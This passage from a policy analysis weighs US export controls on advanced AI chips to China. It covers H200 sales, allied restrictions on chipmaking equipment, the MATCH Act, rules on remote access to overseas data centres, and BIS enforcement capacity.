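As evidence, Borman said that China had obtained some advanced chips despite the controls, but that Chinese factories had not made them. This is good evidence that the factories were behind in mid-2025, but weaker evidence that the controls were the reason, since the factories might have been behind anyway. Estevez partly credited the equipment controls, and said that Chinese companies have to link larger numbers of weaker chips, which costs more and uses more power.

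Nikakhtar's 2023 testimony seems to contradict both men. She wrote that China was ahead of the United States in manufacturing capacity and capability for chips at "10 nm and below". Three years later Estevez said that China had certainly "not reached parity" in advanced chips, and definitely not in equipment.

Nikakhtar and Estevez were comparing different things. Nikakhtar compared chip manufacturing in China with that in the United States, while Estevez compared the chips China can make with the best that American companies sell, many of which are made in Taiwan. The category "10 nm and below" covers the generation of manufacturing technology called 10 nanometres and several later, better ones. China could in principle have more capacity than the United States in that range as a whole and still be unable to make anything like an H200.

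Estevez's comparison is the relevant one for deciding whether to sell the H200, because a Chinese buyer chooses between Nvidia's chip and a Chinese chip, regardless of where Nvidia's is made. His judgement is also more recent, though he acknowledged that he no longer sees the information he had at BIS. Nikakhtar called her claim "well-documented" but cited no source.

China's lag in chips has not left it far behind in AI. When The Wire China suggested that Chinese AI companies were close to their American rivals by some measures, Estevez replied that his team had never expected a huge gap but had tried to keep it as large as possible. He also said the aim was to slow military AI, but neither he nor Borman offered evidence on whether the controls had done so.

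### Whether sales to China pay for American research

One argument Nvidia and the administration made for selling was that revenue from China pays for American research. Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that every licensed sale would "benefit the U.S. economy" (Fortune, 2025).

Nikakhtar had argued against this reasoning in 2023. She said that the United States had for decades sold technology to China in the hope of using the money to "run faster", and that this approach had failed because Chinese subsidies far exceeded what an American company could earn there. She gave no figures for that comparison, and it only partly answers the argument, because an American company that loses sales may still have less to spend on research, however much Beijing spends.

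Estevez replied by quoting his former boss, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, as saying that "Democracy is good for business", which does not address what a company would do without the revenue. But he also worried about lost revenue under the affiliates rule, so he takes the concern more seriously than the quotation suggests. Borman said there was "validity" to the concern.

Macchiavelli had the best evidence that export controls hurt American companies. A 2024 study by Crosignani and colleagues, which he cited, found that American suppliers lost revenue, profits and stock market value after the government restricted exports to their Chinese customers, because they could not easily find other buyers. Borman and Girishankar accepted that controls reduce sales. They argued that a company's position relative to its competitors is what matters, and that losing a sale does less harm than letting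 China catch up and then undercut American products around the world.

The study's result may not apply to Nvidia, which has had more orders than it can fill. TechInsights pointed out in December 2025 that with chips in short supply, Chinese customers would compete directly with existing ones. A chip sold to China then brings in extra money only if China pays more for it, and the 25 percent tariff reduces that gain. The January rule is meant to keep American customers from losing out, so Nvidia can sell China only the chips it can spare. When Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China in November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, cited the backlog of orders for newer chips as a reason overall revenue would not suffer, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

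### Whether sales keep China dependent

The other argument is that Chinese companies will keep relying on American chips if they can buy them, and build their own if they can't. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had long warned that the controls would help Chinese competitors and shut American companies out. Sacks supported selling the H200 as a way to challenge Huawei in its home market.

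Estevez called the dependence argument "specious". In his account, China learns a technology, undercuts foreign suppliers and then takes over the market, so American sales last only until Chinese companies can replace them. He cited Made in China 2025, the industrial plan Beijing published in 2015, seven years before the chip controls. He also doubted that Chinese use of American hardware would give the United States much influence if the AI models running on it were Chinese.

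The plan shows that China already wanted to be self-sufficient before 2022, but the controls may still have affected how fast it moved. Estevez said that nothing his team did would have changed China's course. *Back to the Future*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, says the 2022 controls "turbocharged" the drive for self-reliance. Borman and Girishankar accepted that controls can push China to design around American products, but thought China would have progressed faster without the controls. Macchiavelli suspected that controls speed up Chinese innovation, but admitted that there was little or no empirical evidence on the size of the effect.

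Despite its view of 2022, Rhodium did not support the H20 sales, because it thought Beijing was by then too committed to self-reliance for the administration's plan to work. Within days of the H200 announcement, Sacks himself said, "They're rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025), and China refused most deliveries in 2026. This is strong evidence that selling the H200 would not make China dependent again. It does not show whether China would have stayed dependent for longer if the United States had never restricted its chips, since by 2026 Chinese companies had spent more than three years preparing to do without them.

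## How far American controls should reach abroad

Refusing to sell the H200 keeps advanced chips from China only if Chinese companies cannot make comparable chips or rent them in another country. Washington cannot prevent either by regulating American exporters alone. Dutch and Japanese companies make many of the machines in Chinese chip factories, and foreign data centre operators can rent computing power to Chinese customers.

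### Wolf's two tests

In May 2023 Wolf told Congress that an export control is effective if it stops or hinders the target from getting the item from any source, and counterproductive if foreign competitors take the sales that American companies lose and use the income to overtake them. He added that unpredictable rules can do similar damage, because foreign customers replace even harmless American parts to protect their supply.

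Suppose an American company and a Japanese one sell equally good machines for etching circuits into silicon, and a Chinese factory wants ten. If only the United States bans the sale, the factory buys all ten from the Japanese company, which then has more to spend on research. If both governments ban it, the factory goes without. Wolf did not reject all unilateral controls, but he thought they eventually stop working, and that how soon depends on the product.

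Wolf's model was the coalition of 38 countries that restricted exports to Russia after it invaded Ukraine. Because each member controlled its own exports, the restrictions also covered goods made without any American technology, and allied companies had nothing to gain by removing American parts. He wanted a permanent arrangement of this kind because Russia belongs to the existing export control groups and can veto their decisions. He suggested appointing a senior envoy to negotiate it and giving countries that joined better access to markets. He also wanted Congress to assure allies that the plan was not meant to enrich American companies at their expense.

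Wolf said that Japan, the Netherlands and other allies lacked the broad legal powers that Congress had given BIS, such as the power to restrict a particular foreign company on general security grounds. He therefore expected Japanese and Dutch companies to keep selling China some things that their American competitors could not, even after Japan and the Netherlands adopted new equipment controls.

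### The November 2025 hearing on chipmaking equipment

Wolf testified to Congress again on 20 November 2025, at a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee hearing titled *Export Control Loopholes* (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, 2025). The other witnesses were Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who had worked on export controls at the White House and State Department, and Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

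McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, described gaps much like the ones Wolf had predicted:

| | United States | Netherlands and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to any buyer in China | Bans a set of machines needed for advanced chips | Ban the same set |
| Sales to China's advanced chip factories | Bans all machines | Ban only certain advanced machines |
| Servicing machines in those factories | Bans it | Mostly allow it |
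| Parts for Chinese equipment makers | Bans sales to most of them | Allow most sales |

The most important machines that China could still buy use deep ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only Dutch and Japanese companies make them. China bought 90 from the Dutch company ASML in 2024, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022.

McGuire also cited a congressional investigation into ASML and Tokyo Electron, Japan's main equipment maker. Between 2022 and 2024, they more than tripled their revenue from Chinese companies that American firms could not supply, while their total revenue from China grew by half. This is good evidence that the controls were failing Wolf's first test, but weaker evidence on the second. No American company makes ASML's main product, so many of its extra sales did not take business from an American competitor.

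Ball called the result the "worst of both worlds", in which American companies lost revenue while China kept advancing, according to Medill on the Hill, a Northwestern University news service. He was especially concerned about the parts that Chinese companies need to build their own chipmaking machines.

McGuire proposed two main changes. The first was to ban sales to anyone in China of machines that can process 300-millimetre wafers, the silicon discs used to make all advanced chips. A countrywide ban is easier to enforce than a ban on particular factories, because Chinese companies cannot evade it by passing machines to one another. The second change was to extend the foreign direct product rule to allies. Since December 2024 that rule has covered foreign-made chipmaking machines that contain American parts, or even a single chip made with American technology, but it exempts products from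 33 allied countries. McGuire would suspend the exemption and restore it for each country that matched the American controls.

McGuire argued that no manufacturer could avoid such a rule, because every machine contains chips and nobody can make advanced chips without American technology. If he is right, Wolf's worry about customers removing American parts matters much less for this equipment. But his evidence that the rule already works is weak. He said American equipment makers slowed their sales to restricted Chinese factories in the three months after it took effect, which does not show how Dutch or Japanese companies would respond or whether their governments would cooperate.

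Wolf was more cautious. He told members to define a loophole precisely before closing it and to consider whether a measure would work without unduly harming American industry, according to Citizen Portal's machine-written summary of the hearing, *Experts tell House panel export-control gaps let China build chipmaking capacity* (2025). He also said national security should determine whether the government controls an item. The summary does not record whether he supported McGuire's two proposals.

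Under Wolf's tests, the 300-millimetre ban is most open to question in its effect on older kinds of chip. Factories also use these machines to make them, and the October 2022 controls deliberately left them alone. McGuire wanted to slow production of these chips too, because he expected China's share of it to rise from 34 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2027 and feared that Beijing could use the world's dependence as leverage. This security argument is different from the one for keeping AI chips out of military hands, and it needs its own evidence. The ban would also be expensive, since the major equipment makers each get about 40 percent of their revenue from China. If every ally joined, no foreign rival outside China would gain those sales, so the ban could pass Wolf's second test and still leave American companies with much less to spend on research.

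Wolf and McGuire both used Russia as a precedent. Wolf emphasised that the allies had cooperated, while McGuire pointed out that Washington had applied its rule broadly and then exempted the countries that matched it. Both descriptions can be true, but the invasion of Ukraine gave allies an urgent reason of their own to act. They have been slower to restrict trade with China, so Washington would have to rely more on threats to persuade them.

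### The MATCH Act

A bill in Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, would turn much of McGuire's plan into law. He called it "critical", according to Broadband Breakfast. It would restrict sales to every factory run by five Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei and SMIC, and by their affiliates, as Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* explains. The restrictions would extend to repairs, software updates and technical help. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to impose them through the foreign direct product rule. A foreign company that kept servicing the machines could then face fines or lose access to American technology, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

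Members introduced the bill in the House on 2 April 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April. AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) lists no later action. In June, Representative Baumgartner of Washington tried to attach similar text to another bill through the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Senators from both parties, including Pete Ricketts and Chuck Schumer, introduced a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, which went to the Banking Committee.

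Estevez told The Wire China that he was "not a big fan" of the bill because a blanket rule "takes away that negotiating capability". As under secretary, he had to consider how hard he could push an ally over chips without damaging something else. The governments he dealt with knew that he could invoke the foreign direct product rule. Some preferred him to do so, because they could then blame Washington for the lost sales.

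That last point partly weakens his objection, since a deadline set by Congress would give those governments the same excuse. The bill also leaves time for talks, though it would remove the freedom to accept a partial agreement. Estevez had accepted one on servicing. He said the allies had controlled major repairs, and he saw less need to stop routine maintenance, which he thought Chinese engineers could do themselves. McGuire said allied companies still had staff at SMIC and Huawei factories, and that without ASML's help China probably could not keep its deep ultraviolet machines running.

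Estevez also thought that his negotiations had brought American and allied rules "close to parity". McGuire's comparison of the rules makes that hard to accept for servicing and parts, though the two sides banned most of the same machines throughout China. The 150-day deadline may still be too short. If an ally needs new legislation to match the American rules, as Wolf's 2023 testimony suggests some would, its government could miss the deadline even if it wanted to comply.

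BIS already punishes companies for some sales of foreign-made goods. Wolf cited a $300 million penalty against an American company and its foreign affiliate over shipments to Huawei. In June 2026 the German manufacturer Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for sending Huawei about $72 million of sensors and automotive software, according to BIS (2026). Both cases involved a single Chinese customer, but the MATCH Act could put the US government in conflict with allied governments over some of their largest exporters.

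### Chips in overseas data centres

A Chinese company that cannot import an advanced chip may be able to rent one abroad. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule took some limited steps to restrict this, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Estevez disliked "some of the factors" in the rule, which he did not name, but defended its method. If a country had an agreement with the United States and a company there passed a review, the company could buy more chips than it was likely to need for some time. In return, it had to protect the chips from hackers and intruders and follow rules on remote users.

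He thought those conditions were "still good policy". In the Middle East, he had worried more about Chinese customers using the chips remotely than about companies sending them on to China. He saw no problem with the Trump administration's chip deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, provided they included similar protections.

On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled technology through cloud services (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). An earlier version had stalled in the Senate.

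The administration acted in November without waiting for the bill. Its new rule controls the chips instead of the rental service. A supplier anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner later starts using them for such customers.

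The limit is low by industry standards. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed it. ByteDance's and Tencent's American licences each reportedly covered up to about 132 times as many. Operators cannot necessarily avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work between sites. Suppose a company has two data centres, each with 400 H200s for Chinese customers. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, but if the company runs them as one networked system, BIS adds them together, and the total of 12.7 million requires a licence.

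The government said it wanted to make it harder for companies from these countries to train advanced AI models, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

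Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Wolf warned that this sort of advantage would make allies suspicious of American controls, though Washington may have good reason to trust its own companies more.

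The law firm Morrison Foerster said that the new rule contains "contestable" assertions about whether earlier data centre projects serving Chinese companies were legal. Operators could face penalties for past deals if those were illegal. The 2009 and 2014 opinions are strong evidence that renting out computing power was generally lawful, and Estevez called remote access a "gap" that the government needed to close. A project could still have broken another rule, for instance if its customer was military.

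The November rule does much of what Estevez had asked for earlier in the year. Kurland, another former official, discusses the rule's implications for industry and for competition with China in *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (2026).

### Smuggling and the capacity to enforce the rules

Estevez considered remote access a greater risk than smuggling because of the quantities involved. He accepted that smugglers could get chips into China, and noted that prosecutors were indicting people for it on the day Trump announced the H200 sales. But he doubted that smuggling, which he described as "a little drip here, a little drip there," could supply as many chips as Chinese AI companies need.

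The case of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, may test that judgement. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported suspicions that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Officials also suspect it of passing on the chips themselves. According to Johnson, its deals with Nvidia reportedly came to $12 billion, and some of the chips may have gone to China. If a tenth did, they would be worth $1.2 billion, half of what Nvidia earned from licensed Hopper sales to China in its third quarter. Nobody has established the actual share, so the case does not yet refute Estevez, but a single large intermediary could move far more than a drip.

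He said the bureau's "175 or so" federal officers were too few to stop chips that are made outside the United States, exported legally to a third country and then smuggled into China. When his interviewer pointed out that BIS had only two enforcement officers in mainland China and one in Hong Kong, he agreed this was not enough, but he thought officials had to stop the chips before they got there.

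Wolf told Congress in 2023 that BIS needed "massively larger" funding, and complained that the administration's proposed budget for export controls was flat once he excluded computing costs and an unrelated programme. He said that more rules require more people to write and explain them, license exceptions and investigate violations, and that engineers who understand the technology can earn more in industry. He wanted BIS to buy commercial trade data and hire specialists who could use it to find suspicious distributors and resellers. He cited a CSIS estimate that an extra $25 million a year for five years would significantly improve enforcement and speed up licensing.

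Since then the bureau has lost experienced staff. At the November 2025 hearing, Wolf attributed the staffing gaps to the administration's restructuring and layoffs, and urged Congress to help BIS recruit technical experts, Mandarin speakers and people with intelligence experience. Estevez blamed the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, for spreading distrust of career officials, and said some were forced out and many others left. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) found that the bureau was also processing licence applications more slowly, which the law firm attributed partly to staff turnover and partly to a long government shutdown.

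BIS did not write the November rule. Its press release, BIS (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. The bureau will still have to process the new applications from exporters shipping to five more countries and from data centres trying to keep their Chinese customers.
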